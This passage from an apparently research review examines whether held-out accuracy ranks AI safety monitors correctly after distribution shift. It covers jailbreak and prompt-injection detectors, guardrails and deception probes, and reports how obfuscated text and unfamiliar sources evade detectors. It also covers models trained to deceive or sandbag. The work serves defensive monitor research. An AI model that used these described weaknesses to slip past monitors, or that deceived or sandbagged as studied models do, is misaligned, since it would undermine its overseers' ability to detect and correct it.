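Label noise does not appear in the formula, but Sanyal and colleagues prove in one example that fitting more wrong labels makes a classifier more sensitive to irrelevant features. The second condition matters because a shift in a direction unrelated to the weights would largely cancel out, as in Miller and colleagues' theorem.

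### Did the benchmarks test for shortcuts?

A positive correlation is weak evidence that models avoid shortcuts if the shortcuts still work on the shifted data. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that shortcuts do still work in most popular benchmarks. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues call a benchmark misspecified if its shift does not make relying on shortcuts harmful. According to an earlier paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, the central condition for avoiding this is that the shortcut must either reverse its relationship with the label or become much weaker after the shift. Benchmarks with such a reversal do not show a strong positive correlation.

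Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) uses X-rays of collapsed lungs to illustrate the problem. Many of the images contained a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosing the condition. A classifier that looks for the tube can miss undiagnosed patients and still do well at any hospital whose images also come from treated patients, so testing it at a second such hospital would not reveal the problem.

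Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited datasets from two widely used collections, WILDS and DomainBed, and found that most showed accuracy on the line. This would help to explain an earlier result. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), which introduced DomainBed, found that ordinary training, done carefully, matched methods designed for new domains. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend looking for data from natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change how features relate to the label.

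The audit gives us less reason to generalise from these benchmarks to shifts that break shortcuts. It does not show that held-out accuracy usually fails in practice, because many real shifts may resemble the benchmarks. If researchers select datasets because they lack accuracy on the line, we also cannot use those datasets to estimate how common that pattern is.

### What an average can hide

Accuracy on the line can hold for a whole dataset but fail for a large part of it. Salaudeen and colleagues trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and developed OODSelect to find such parts. It searches for a set of shifted examples, of a chosen size, on which the correlation between held-out and shifted accuracy is as low as possible. They selected the examples using one group of models and measured the correlation on another, so the result does not depend on quirks of the models used in the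 search.

The table gives the correlation across all shifted examples and across a large subset that OODSelect found. The last column uses only how the models rank.

| Dataset | Shifted examples | Correlation, all | Subset size | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments (toxic text) | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
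| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife) | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| VLCS (objects) | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| PACS (drawings and photographs) | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

CivilComments is the closest of these to a safety monitor's task, since the classifier must flag toxic comments. Held-out accuracy correlates almost perfectly with accuracy across all the shifted comments, but on a subset of nearly half of them, models with higher held-out accuracy almost always do worse. Difficulty does not explain this reversal, because the correlation was 0.98 on the 25,000 comments that models most often got wrong, the same as on random sets of that size.

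The results are less consistent when only the ranking of the models matters, as in selection. For hospital 5 and PACS, the rank correlation on the subset is positive, so models with extreme scores may explain the negative figure. But a smaller subset of 15,000 images from hospital 5 had a rank correlation of −0.71. Salaudeen and colleagues repeated the chest X-ray analysis so that no architecture appeared in both groups of models, and the inverse pattern weakened but did not disappear.

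It is harder to say what the examples in each subset have in common. In the chest X-ray subset, 68% of patients had one of a group of lung-lining conditions, compared with 61% overall. Salaudeen and colleagues asked AI models to describe how the photograph subset differed from the other photographs, but the descriptions were inconsistent.

Shortcuts may not be the only cause, because classifiers can also differ in how readily they flag anything. Suppose 10% of comments are toxic. One classifier catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the others, for an accuracy of 93.5%. A more cautious classifier catches 50% and wrongly flags 1%, for an accuracy of 94.1%. The second has higher accuracy but does much worse on toxic comments, even if both rank the comments in the same order. This could account for part of the CivilComments result. It is less likely to explain the chest X-ray result, because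 the share of images without an abnormal finding was almost the same in the subset as overall.

The method is also designed to find the worst case. If held-out accuracy ranks models backwards on half the examples but correctly on the whole dataset, it must rank them correctly on the other half by enough to outweigh the reversal. Choosing the model with the best held-out score therefore still gives good average accuracy. That choice is a mistake only if the reversed examples matter more, and a developer usually lacks the labels needed to find them in advance. Salaudeen and colleagues write in the published abstract that the positive correlation "can be an artifact" of pooling different examples, where they had written "is often an artifact" in an earlier version.

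### What carries over to monitors

Probes resemble the classifiers in the Camelyon17 experiment of Teney and colleagues in that both are linear and read frozen features. However, the Camelyon17 networks had already learned from the tumour labels, so the same shortcuts may have shaped both their features and the final layer. A language model usually learns its features from general text, before anyone collects labels for a monitor. This could make the shortcuts less prominent, or it could make more of them available to a probe. The Camelyon17 result shows only that a pool of linear classifiers can vary enough for the ranking to reverse.

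The number of training epochs produced most of the decline among the standard classifiers. A logistic probe trained to its single best solution has no exact equivalent, but regularisation strength plays a similar role, because stopping early also keeps weights small. Developers who try several strengths may therefore create the same kind of variation. Choosing among layers or training sets probably creates more variation, because the layer affects which features a probe can use and the training set affects which ones are useful for fitting the labels.

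Small probes are also more prone to memorising label errors than their size suggests. A linear classifier with as many features as training examples can generally fit any set of labels, including wrong ones. A probe that reads 5,000 activations and learns from 2,000 conversations can therefore fit every error unless regularisation prevents it. The usual selection rule will reject such a probe if it also scores worse on held-out data. Sanyal and colleagues found the dangerous case, in which held-out accuracy keeps improving while the memorised errors do more damage after the data distribution shifts.

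Prompted monitors are less like the classifiers in these studies, because they do not learn from the developer's training data. Miller and colleagues found that models pretrained on ImageNet and applied to CIFAR-10 without further training followed a separate line and lost less accuracy after the shift. A prompted model may therefore score lower than a trained classifier on held-out data but higher after the shift. Prompted models are also hard to rank against each other. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) reports that even benchmarks of similar skills rank language models in contradictory orders, and that the rankings agree better if every model first receives the same fine-tuning for the benchmark.

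Most of the evidence for accuracy on the line is about accuracy on tasks where every class is common. Safety monitors look for attacks and deception, which are rare, and developers care about the detection rate at a low false-alarm rate. That detection rate depends on a small part of the score range. According to Stanford HAI, the benchmark researchers would still like to study how measures other than accuracy behave under distribution shift.

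Rare positives also make validation scores unreliable. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested methods for removing shortcuts from image classifiers when the validation data held very few examples of the rarest group. The validation scores, which averaged accuracy over groups, were much too high. On photographs of faces, selecting by them also favoured the wrong place in the network to apply a correction, although on a simpler dataset it favoured the right one. If there are only two rare examples, and each of 100 classifiers has an even chance of getting each one right, about 25 will get both right and look perfect on the rare group.

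The image studies covered more kinds of shift than most monitor developers can test. Training more probes improves the estimate of the correlation on one shifted dataset, but doesn't show whether the correlation holds on another. If held-out accuracy ranked a pool of monitors correctly on all five of a developer's shifted datasets, and those five were a random sample of the shifts the monitor will encounter, the ranking could still be reversed on up to 45% of those shifts, at 95% confidence.

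## Does held-out accuracy rank misuse detectors correctly?

Misuse detectors flag prompts that ask for harmful help or try to get round a model's safeguards. Several researchers have found that these detectors lose accuracy, often a great deal, on prompts from a source absent from the training data. There is less evidence about whether held-out scores still rank detectors correctly on such prompts, because few studies report both the held-out score and the new-source score for a whole pool of detectors. In the small pools that allow a comparison, the detector with the best held-out score was sometimes the best on the new source and sometimes among the worst.

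### Leaving out a whole dataset

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combined 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts included direct requests for harmful help, jailbreaks (prompts written to bypass a model's safety training), attempts to extract a secret password, and indirect prompt injections (instructions that an attacker hides in an email or other document for an AI agent to read). The harmless prompts included office emails from the energy company Enron and ordinary questions and instructions. Fomin trained linear probes on final-layer activations from Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, taken at the end of the user's message.

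Fomin scored the probes in two ways. Five-fold cross-validation shuffled all the datasets together, so every test prompt came from a dataset that was also in the training data. Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation tested each probe on a dataset excluded from its training, leaving out each dataset in turn. The AUROC was 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.912 when whole datasets were left out. A conventional test set from the same sources gave 0.997, so it did not reveal the drop. Part of the drop may come from pooling scores from separately trained probes, which can be on different scales.

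Six datasets had official test sets, so their accuracies can be compared directly:

| Dataset | Accuracy, dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Mosscap (password attacks) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Enron (harmless emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard (mixed) | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Qualifire (mixed) | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Jayavibhav (mixed) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Deepset (mixed) | 80.2% | 77.7% |

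This is strong evidence that the probe generally loses accuracy on a dataset left out of its training, although the loss varies from 1 to 25 percentage points. High accuracy on a dataset when it was included in training did not indicate that the probe would stay accurate without that training data.

Fomin made the same comparison for probes on three other base models. Their AUROCs fell from 0.999 in cross-validation to 0.920 on new datasets, from 0.998 to 0.845, and from 0.998 to 0.829. The Llama probe, which fell from 0.996 to 0.912, had the lowest cross-validated score of the four but the second-highest score on new datasets. However, the probe with the highest cross-validated score was also the best on new datasets, so choosing by cross-validation from these four would have given no regret and a gain of about 0.04 over a random pick. Without that probe, the same rule would have chosen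 one of the two at 0.998, both of which did much worse than the Llama probe on new datasets.

Four probes are too few to tell a weak ranking from no ranking, since a random pick would find the best one a quarter of the time. The order also depends on the measure. On left-out datasets, the Llama probe was more accurate than the probe on Google's Gemma model (81.8% against 68.3%), but the Gemma probe had the higher AUROC. A single threshold may work badly on some datasets, since the best threshold for the Llama probe ranged from 0.01 on some left-out datasets to 0.73 on another.

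A developer usually has to monitor a particular model, so comparing probes on the same model would be more useful. On Llama-3.1-8B after the shift, the linear probe scored 0.912, a small neural network scored 0.841, and a probe that read the output of a sparse autoencoder scored 0.838. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites activations as a much longer list of features that are meant to be easier to interpret, with nearly all of them zero for any one prompt. Fomin gives no cross-validated scores for the neural network or the sparse-autoencoder probe, so we cannot tell whether cross-validation would have ranked the three designs correctly.

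The choice of layer also made a large difference. Moving the Llama probe from layer 31 to layer 19 lowered its average accuracy on left-out datasets from 81.8% to 71.6%, and its accuracy on BIPIA, a collection of indirect injections, from 63% to 7%. Fomin compared layers by leave-one-dataset-out accuracy, so the results do not show which layer would have scored highest in cross-validation.

### Dataset identity as a shortcut

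A probe can do well in cross-validation by learning which dataset each prompt came from. Six of Fomin's datasets contained only attacks and five contained only harmless prompts, so a probe that recognises Enron emails can label all of them correctly without learning anything about attacks.

We estimate from Fomin's counts that a monitor could label about 90% of the prompts correctly, with an AUROC of about 0.97, just by recognising each prompt's dataset and scoring the prompt by that dataset's share of attacks. In practice, a classifier trained to identify the dataset from sparse-autoencoder features was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

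The gap between cross-validation and leave-one-dataset-out accuracy averaged 12.5 points across five datasets that contained both attacks and harmless prompts, so single-class datasets do not account for the whole loss.

To find features that depended on particular datasets, Fomin compared each feature's weight in the full probe with its weight when one dataset was missing:

retention = lowest value of (weight with one dataset left out ÷ weight with all datasets)

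For example, if a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe and 0.5 when Mosscap is left out, its retention is at most 0.25. Fomin counted features with retention below 0.5 as shortcuts, and 14 of the top 50 (28%) met this criterion. The share depends heavily on the cut-off. It would be 14% at 0.3 and 56% at 0.7.

Some of these features only indicated which dataset a prompt came from, such as one that responded to the signatures in Enron emails. Others separated attacks from harmless prompts, but only with a certain mix of datasets. One feature kept just 3% of its weight when Fomin left out the Jayavibhav dataset.

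Removing the shortcut features hardly changed the average AUROC on left-out datasets, which went from 0.867 to 0.866. AUROC rose by about 3 points on Deepset and fell by about 2 on Jayavibhav. Either the remaining features carried much of the same information or the shortcuts were not the main cause of the performance gap. Fomin treats retention as a diagnostic for probes and does not claim it explains the gap.

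Fomin also tried seven training methods meant to help classifiers generalise to new domains, and none closed the gap. Preliminary tests covered group DRO, which concentrates training on the group with the highest loss, and domain-adversarial training, which discourages classifiers from using features that reveal a prompt's source. Accuracy rose by 13 points on BIPIA but fell by 9 on Mosscap, and the results changed with the random seed. These methods may therefore produce candidates that fail on different datasets, making it harder for the developer to choose among them.

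### Near-perfect probes that missed most attacks

Probes trained on narrower data can lose far more. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained two probes on each of seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. One probe's malicious training prompts came from BeaverTailsEval and the other's from ForbiddenQuestions, while the harmless prompts for both came from Alpaca. All 14 probes scored at least 98.8% on held-out data.

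The 14 probes caught between 0% and 30.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a dataset absent from their training. They also wrongly flagged between 5% and 21% of the harmless prompts in Dolly, which was also new to them. Nine of the probes flagged a larger share of Dolly's harmless prompts than of HarmBench's harmful requests.

The probes seem to have learned how malicious prompts are phrased. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite attacks as harmless requests with the same structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Probes trained on the original attacks correctly classified only 8% to 37% of the harmless versions. After GPT-4o paraphrased those versions to change their structure, accuracy on the two datasets tested rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as a question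 about how to kill a Python process.

These results show a general loss of accuracy but no reversal in ranking. We can score each probe after the shift by averaging its accuracy on Dolly and HarmBench, which gives harmless prompts and attacks equal weight. For each of the seven models, the probe with the higher held-out accuracy also had the higher average. In six cases that was the probe trained on BeaverTailsEval, so this is closer to one comparison repeated than to seven independent ones. The two probes' held-out accuracies also differed by less than a point, and their held-out sets contained different attacks.

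Held-out accuracy did not indicate which model's probe would do best on other datasets. Of the seven probes trained on BeaverTailsEval, only the one on Gemma-3-27B scored 100% on held-out data. Its average accuracy on Dolly and HarmBench was 47.9%, below the seven-probe average of 52.7% and the best score of 57.5%. The rank correlation between held-out accuracy and this average was about −0.1, which is consistent with no relationship, although seven probes are too few to rule out a moderate correlation in either direction.

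### Jailbreak classifiers on unseen sources

Text classifiers have the same problem. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) collected about 43,500 prompts from nine sources. They first shuffled the sources together for an ordinary held-out test, then trained on four sources and tested on the other five. In another test, they kept the original sources but disguised the text by replacing letters with digits, misspelling words and adding invisible characters.

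Five of their classifiers used word or character frequencies. These were three linear support vector machines (SVMs), a random forest, and LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees. Two others, DeBERTa-v3 and Gemma-2-2B, were fine-tuned language models.

| Classifier | Held-out accuracy | Attacks caught, unseen sources | Accuracy, disguised text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 97.3% | 66.5% | 72.9% |
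| LightGBM | 96.6% | 26.0% | 94.5% |
| SVM, words | 96.2% | 27.0% | 90.3% |
| SVM, words and characters | 96.1% | 23.4% | 92.8% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 96.1% | 47.9% | 57.3% |
| Random forest | 95.8% | 6.0% | 93.5% |
| SVM, characters | 95.6% | 24.1% | 92.8% |

Someone choosing by held-out accuracy would pick Gemma-2-2B. It is the best classifier in the pool on unseen sources, where it detects attacks at a rate 35 points above the average classifier's. But on disguised text, it is 12 points less accurate than average and nearly 22 points less accurate than LightGBM.

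If a developer could use only the five frequency-based classifiers, the rule would pick LightGBM. It was the best of the five on disguised text and within a point of the best on unseen sources, where it caught 26.0% of attacks against an average of 21.3%. Most of that gain came from avoiding the random forest, since the other four, including LightGBM, averaged 25.1%. General loss was a much bigger problem here, because even the best of the five missed 73% of the attacks.

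In the unseen-source test, the word-based SVM flagged about 7 of the 100 harmless prompts, LightGBM about 3 and the random forest none, so their ranking by detection rate may partly reflect how readily each one flags any prompt. The scores in the first two columns also come from separately trained copies of each classifier, because Majhi and colleagues had to retrain without the five test sources. The comparison therefore ranks classifier designs, and individual trained monitors could rank differently.

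Mamba-130M, a small language model, looks like an exception, possibly because its training data included the five sources. It caught 97.5% of the attacks from those sources despite a held-out accuracy of only 95.8%. Gemma-2-2B also did almost perfectly on this test when Majhi and colleagues trained it on all nine sources.

A cascade may not fix the loss. When LightGBM screened prompts and passed only uncertain cases to Mamba-130M, it confidently labelled 72% of the attacks from unseen sources as harmless, so they never reached the stronger model.

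Holding out a type of attack can be a much milder test than holding out a source. In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) compared eight classifiers on known jailbreaks. The best was BERT, a fine-tuned language model, with an AUROC of 0.997. They then retrained it without one jailbreak strategy at a time, such as role play or an appeal to ethics. Its AUROC on the left-out strategy was 0.99 or higher all five times. However, it missed 8% of the ethical appeals when they were left out, compared with 2% of jailbreaks in the ordinary test.

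The other jailbreaks and the harmless prompts still came from the same collections, so the classifier could use much of what it had learned about them. Fomin's results also suggest that the source of a prompt can matter more than the type of attack. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain direct harmful requests, but the Llama probe caught 91% of one and 43% of the other when each was left out of training. Hawkins and colleagues tested only BERT on new strategies, so their experiment is evidence that overall performance drops little under a mild shift, but it can't show whether held-out accuracy ranks detectors correctly.

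### Released guardrails

Many developers choose among finished detectors, often called guardrails, instead of training their own. The order of these products changes with the kind of attack. Fomin compared two of Meta's guardrails with the Llama probe, setting the probe's threshold to match each guardrail's false-alarm rate on harmless datasets:

| Attack type | Llama Guard, 3.0% false alarms | Probe, 3.0% | Prompt Guard 2, 0.4% false alarms | Probe, 0.4% |
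|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | 97.4% | 63.9% | 36.7% | 45.8% |
| Jailbreaks | 28.9% | 55.6% | 48.5% | 20.4% |
| Indirect injections | 27.4% | 60.4% | 37.3% | 20.5% |
| Password extraction | 15.2% | 54.1% | 100.0% | 11.5% |

A developer who tested Llama Guard and the probe only on direct requests would prefer Llama Guard, but the probe caught about twice as many jailbreaks and indirect injections. The ranking also depends on the false-alarm rate. The probe caught 68% of indirect injections at its default threshold, compared with 37% for Prompt Guard 2, but it caught fewer than Prompt Guard 2 when Fomin matched their false-alarm rates.

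Majhi and colleagues tested six released guardrails without retraining them and scored each by F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of flagged prompts that are attacks. IBM's Granite Guardian came first on the nine mixed sources, with 0.757, and scored 0.901 on the five sources from the unseen-source test, but came third on disguised text. ProtectAI's prompt-injection detector came second on the mixed sources, with 0.721, and first on disguised text, with 0.695, but scored 0.004 on the five sources.

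F1 can mislead on the five-source test because 97% of its prompts are attacks, so a detector that flagged every prompt would score 0.985. Meta's PromptGuard-86M had the highest F1 there, 0.984, but it flagged all 100 harmless prompts.

The guardrail results show that a ranking on one public collection may not hold on another. They are only indirect evidence about held-out accuracy, because the companies trained these products on other data and for different purposes. Llama Guard, for example, screens for harmful content, and many jailbreaks contain none on the surface. The changes in ranking probably reflect differences in coverage as well as any reliance on shortcuts.

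### Probes that carried over well

McKenzie and colleagues' probes are the main counterexample to the claim that detectors generally do much worse on data unlike their training data. McKenzie and colleagues trained the probes on synthetic conversations written by GPT-4o and tested them on six outside datasets, including medical notes, mental health posts and attempts to provoke harmful replies. The probes' mean AUROC was 0.916 on Llama-3.3-70B, 0.913 on Gemma-3-27B and still 0.887 on the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

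Their training data may explain much of the difference. GPT-4o wrote the high-stakes and low-stakes examples in pairs of similar length that shared a subject, type of user, tone and language. So a probe could not separate the classes by recognising which source an example came from, as it could in the datasets used by Fomin and by Wang and colleagues. The probe also did much better on the outside data than a classifier based on word statistics, which suggests that it had learned more than vocabulary.

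The test was also easier in some ways. McKenzie and colleagues removed ambiguous conversations, and GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data. They also calculated AUROC within each dataset, so the probe did not need one threshold that worked across all the datasets.

They chose the probe's layer by cross-validation on only the synthetic data, using an early version of the probe. They then chose how to combine the token activations by comparing AUROC on development examples from four of the six outside datasets. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, had the highest mean AUROC, above 0.95. On the test data, a softmax probe, which gives more weight to tokens with higher scores, did slightly better, so choosing the attention probe lost little performance. But because this choice used data from the shifted sources, it is not evidence for the usual rule of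 choosing by held-out accuracy alone.

The probe from the chosen layer did well, which is consistent with held-out accuracy being a useful guide. But McKenzie and colleagues did not compare the layers on the outside datasets, so this result does not test whether held-out accuracy ranks them correctly. Cross-validated accuracy rose up to layer 30 and then declined slowly, so several nearby layers had similar scores and might have performed differently on the outside datasets.

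Only two of the outside datasets, Mental Health and Aya Redteaming, had no development examples. On Aya Redteaming, the probes beat every language-model monitor except the largest, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, but on Mental Health they did worse than almost all of them. These two datasets also account for the gap between the fine-tuned monitors based on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B. Those monitors performed similarly on the other four, so even scores on several real datasets did not reveal the difference.

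## Does it rank deception detectors correctly?

Deception detectors often fail on kinds of deception that were absent from their training data, and some score honest answers as more deceptive than lies. The evidence that held-out scores misrank these detectors is weaker. In one comparison, the order of three detectors reversed after the test data shifted, but other figures from the same experiment show no reversal. Among four probe designs trained on 28 varied families of examples, the ones with the best held-out scores also did best after the shift. The evidence supports a general loss of performance after a shift and shows that held-out rankings can be unreliable, but it does not establish that those rankings reverse.

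### The label depends on what the model believes

A reader can usually tell whether a prompt asks for help with a cyberattack, but a false answer is harder to classify because the same words may be a lie, a mistake or a line spoken in character. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief to achieve some outcome. The label therefore depends on what the model believes and what it is trying to do. They argue that the main obstacle to progress is a lack of examples that researchers can label with confidence.

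Some deceptive behaviour may be only a reflex. An opossum plays dead by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent believes. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the opossum. A detector that catches one kind of deception might miss the other, so results from a test set that mixes them can be confusing.

Language models seldom deceive without encouragement, so researchers create scenarios that encourage it. In one common scenario, the model plays a trading bot that receives an insider tip, trades on it and then has to report to its boss. Researchers label a report that hides the tip as deceptive, but the model may be treating the exchange as fiction. Smith and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the job of the person who wrote various prompts. It very often guessed an AI safety or machine learning researcher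 for prompts from MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure, but seldom did so for prompts from real users.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim, so Gemini may have believed it even though it was false.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) met a similar problem in *Telling FIBS*. They trained a model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider and deny this when asked, but behave normally with free users. At a 2% false-alarm rate, their probe flagged 94% of the denials to enterprise customers and only 2% of the denials to free users. They suggest that the persona that free users meet may not believe it has a hidden goal. If so, its denials are honest and should not be flagged.

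To avoid judging intent, Hollinsworth and colleagues label "knowing falsehoods", statements the model believes to be false. Their training examples contradict either the earlier conversation or a well-known fact, so nobody has to investigate each model's beliefs. Smith and colleagues see merit in this approach but point out that role-play and changed beliefs make falsehoods hard to label too. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) add that to prove a model is lying, researchers must first show what it believes, which is itself a form of lie detection. Test sets therefore tend to contain lies that some method can already detect.

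The definition of a lie can decide which detector looks best. If a model playing a conspiracy theorist says that the Moon landing was a hoax, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) counts this as a lie because it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. In the paper's tests, the persona's beliefs are the opposite of the facts. When true and false answers both appear under the same persona prompt, labelling them by the persona's beliefs instead would turn an AUROC of 0.9 into 0.1 and exactly reverse the ranking of the detectors.

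### The Apollo probe and its layer

Much of the later work builds on a probe from the safety organisation Apollo Research, which Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) described in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. They gave Llama-3.3-70B pairs of instructions, one to act as an honest person and the other as a deceptive one, each followed by the same factual statement. They trained the probe to tell from the activations which instruction the model had received, leaving out the last five tokens of each statement. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that leaving these out kept the probe from simply learning whether the statement was true.

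The probe reached AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 on staged deception, which included role-play, insider trading and deliberate underperformance on tests (sandbagging). These examples are very unlike the training pairs, so a probe's performance does not always drop sharply on new data. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported a detection rate of at least 96% at a 1% false-alarm rate, but Cooney and colleagues found that the released code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of whole responses. When they corrected this, the detection rate on role-play fell to 73.2%.

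Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues read the activations at layer 22 of 80. They chose this layer by its performance on separate role-play examples, according to von Klinski and colleagues. When von Klinski and colleagues rebuilt the probe and instead chose the layer in the usual way, by held-out accuracy on the training pairs with ties going to the earliest layer, they got layer 4.

On answers from models playing personas such as flat-earthers and medieval physicians, layer 22 had an AUROC of 0.862 and layer 4 had 0.645. Choosing by held-out accuracy meant using layer 4, which lowered AUROC by about 0.22.

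Another test gave the opposite result. One prompt, for example, asked for the answer to a sum to be written in square brackets, and the researchers supplied a correct answer in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. The AUROC was 0.520 at layer 4 and 0.170 at layer 22, so the layer-22 probe usually scored the wrong answer that followed the instruction as more honest than the correct one.

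Layer 4, chosen using the held-out pairs, averaged 0.54 across all five tests, and layer 22, chosen using the role-play data, averaged 0.52. Layer 4 was little better than guessing on most tests, while layer 22 did very well on some and very badly on others. Layer 4 was probably chosen because the held-out pairs differ only in their instructions, and an early layer is enough to tell the two wordings apart.

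### Training on one kind of deception and testing on another

In August 2026 a single researcher tested how well probes transfer between three of the Apollo datasets: role-play, insider trading and sandbagging. For each of five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, the researcher trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on the other two, which gave 30 transfers.

On held-out examples from the same dataset, each model's mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91. Across the 30 transfers to a different dataset, the mean was 0.468. Probes trained on role-play and tested on sandbagging did especially badly, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273. Without those five transfers, the mean would be about 0.52, which is still close to guessing.

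An AUROC below 0.5 means that a probe tends to score honest examples above deceptive ones. Every probe in a pool could fall below 0.5 after a shift and still rank in the same order as on held-out data, so an AUROC below 0.5 doesn't by itself show that the ranking of probes has reversed.

Across the three Llama models, AUROC on held-out role-play rose with model size, from 0.863 to 0.908 to 0.936. On sandbagging, the corresponding probes scored 0.205, 0.221 and 0.157, so the probe with the best held-out score did worst. But three probes, each on a different model, are very weak evidence that the ranking reverses.

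The test has other limits. All the responses came from Llama-3.3-70B, so a lie by that model may not contradict anything a much smaller model believes. The datasets also have different formats, with free-form dialogue for role-play and multiple-choice answers for sandbagging. Probes trained and tested on sandbagging scored between 0.99 and 1.00 even on the smallest model, which suggests they may have relied on format or style rather than deception.

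The choice of layer may also matter. The researcher read every model at 27.5% of its depth, to match Apollo's layer 22 of 80. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, used layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, about halfway through the model, because earlier work had found that it transferred best. Before they tried to select more transferable directions, their role-play probe scored 0.606 on sandbagging, compared with 0.157 for the same model in the August test. Other training settings may explain part of the difference. Even so, a candidate pool with both probes would have offered a choice between a slightly useful detector and a badly misleading one.

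### Several detectors before and after a shift

Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues published the benchmark Liars' Bench in 2025. It covers six scenarios and includes both prompted lies and lies instilled by fine-tuning. Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues tested Apollo-style probes and a classifier that asks the model unrelated yes-or-no questions after a possible lie. Cooney and colleagues report that both performed near chance in many of the settings.

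Some of the labels in Liars' Bench are doubtful. In one scenario, a model counts as lying if it answers a dangerous science question correctly in a neutral setting but wrongly when the user mentions a harmful purpose. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the official answers used to label Llama-3.3-70B's responses. It disagreed with the official answer for 34% of the responses labelled "lying" and 13% of those labelled "honest". If every disputed label were wrong, a detector that perfectly separated lies from honest answers would have an AUROC of only about 0.77. The real effect is probably smaller, because a model that mistakenly believes a wrong official answer is still lying if it deliberately gives a different one.

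Natarajan and colleagues tested the Apollo design on ten datasets, including parts of Liars' Bench and MASK, using Google's Gemma-2-9B. The standard probe's AUROC ranged from 0.374 on one part of MASK to 0.984 on a Liars' Bench game, with a mean of 0.689. When a separate probe was trained on each dataset, it scored at least 0.993 on held-out examples from nine of the ten. The activations therefore contained enough information to separate the labels, although some of it may have been about format.

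They also trained 2,000 probes with different instruction pairs, facts, tokens and layers. The instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance on deception data, and the layer for 2.7%. Held-out accuracy may be a poor way to choose the instruction pair, because each probe's held-out examples use its own pair. A higher score may only mean that the two instructions are easier to tell apart.

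The personas of von Klinski and colleagues can be used to compare nine earlier probes on Llama-3.3-70B. In the first test, the honest answers followed an ordinary assistant prompt and the false ones followed a persona prompt, so a probe could succeed just by detecting which prompt was used. In the second, both kinds of answer followed the persona prompt. The last column shows the brackets test results.

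| What the probe was trained on | Different prompts | Shared persona prompt | Brackets test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play with a reason to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Honest and untruthful instructions | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
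| Honest and dishonest instructions (Apollo) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| True and false statements outside a chat | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.956 |

Choosing by the first column would select the role-play probe. Under the shared persona prompt, that probe scored 0.18 above the average of the nine and 0.08 below the best. The rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.5, so the first score was a useful but imperfect guide. It could still be very misleading for an individual probe. The one trained on "Did you lie?" scored only 0.04 below the role-play probe in the first column but far below chance in the second.

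The rank correlation between the first column and the brackets test is about −0.1, which is consistent with no relationship given only nine probes. The role-play probe still beat the average by 0.17, but every probe except the last scored well below 0.5. None of the nine was trained on these personas, so the first column is not strictly a held-out score. The comparison shows how well success on one staged test predicts success on another.

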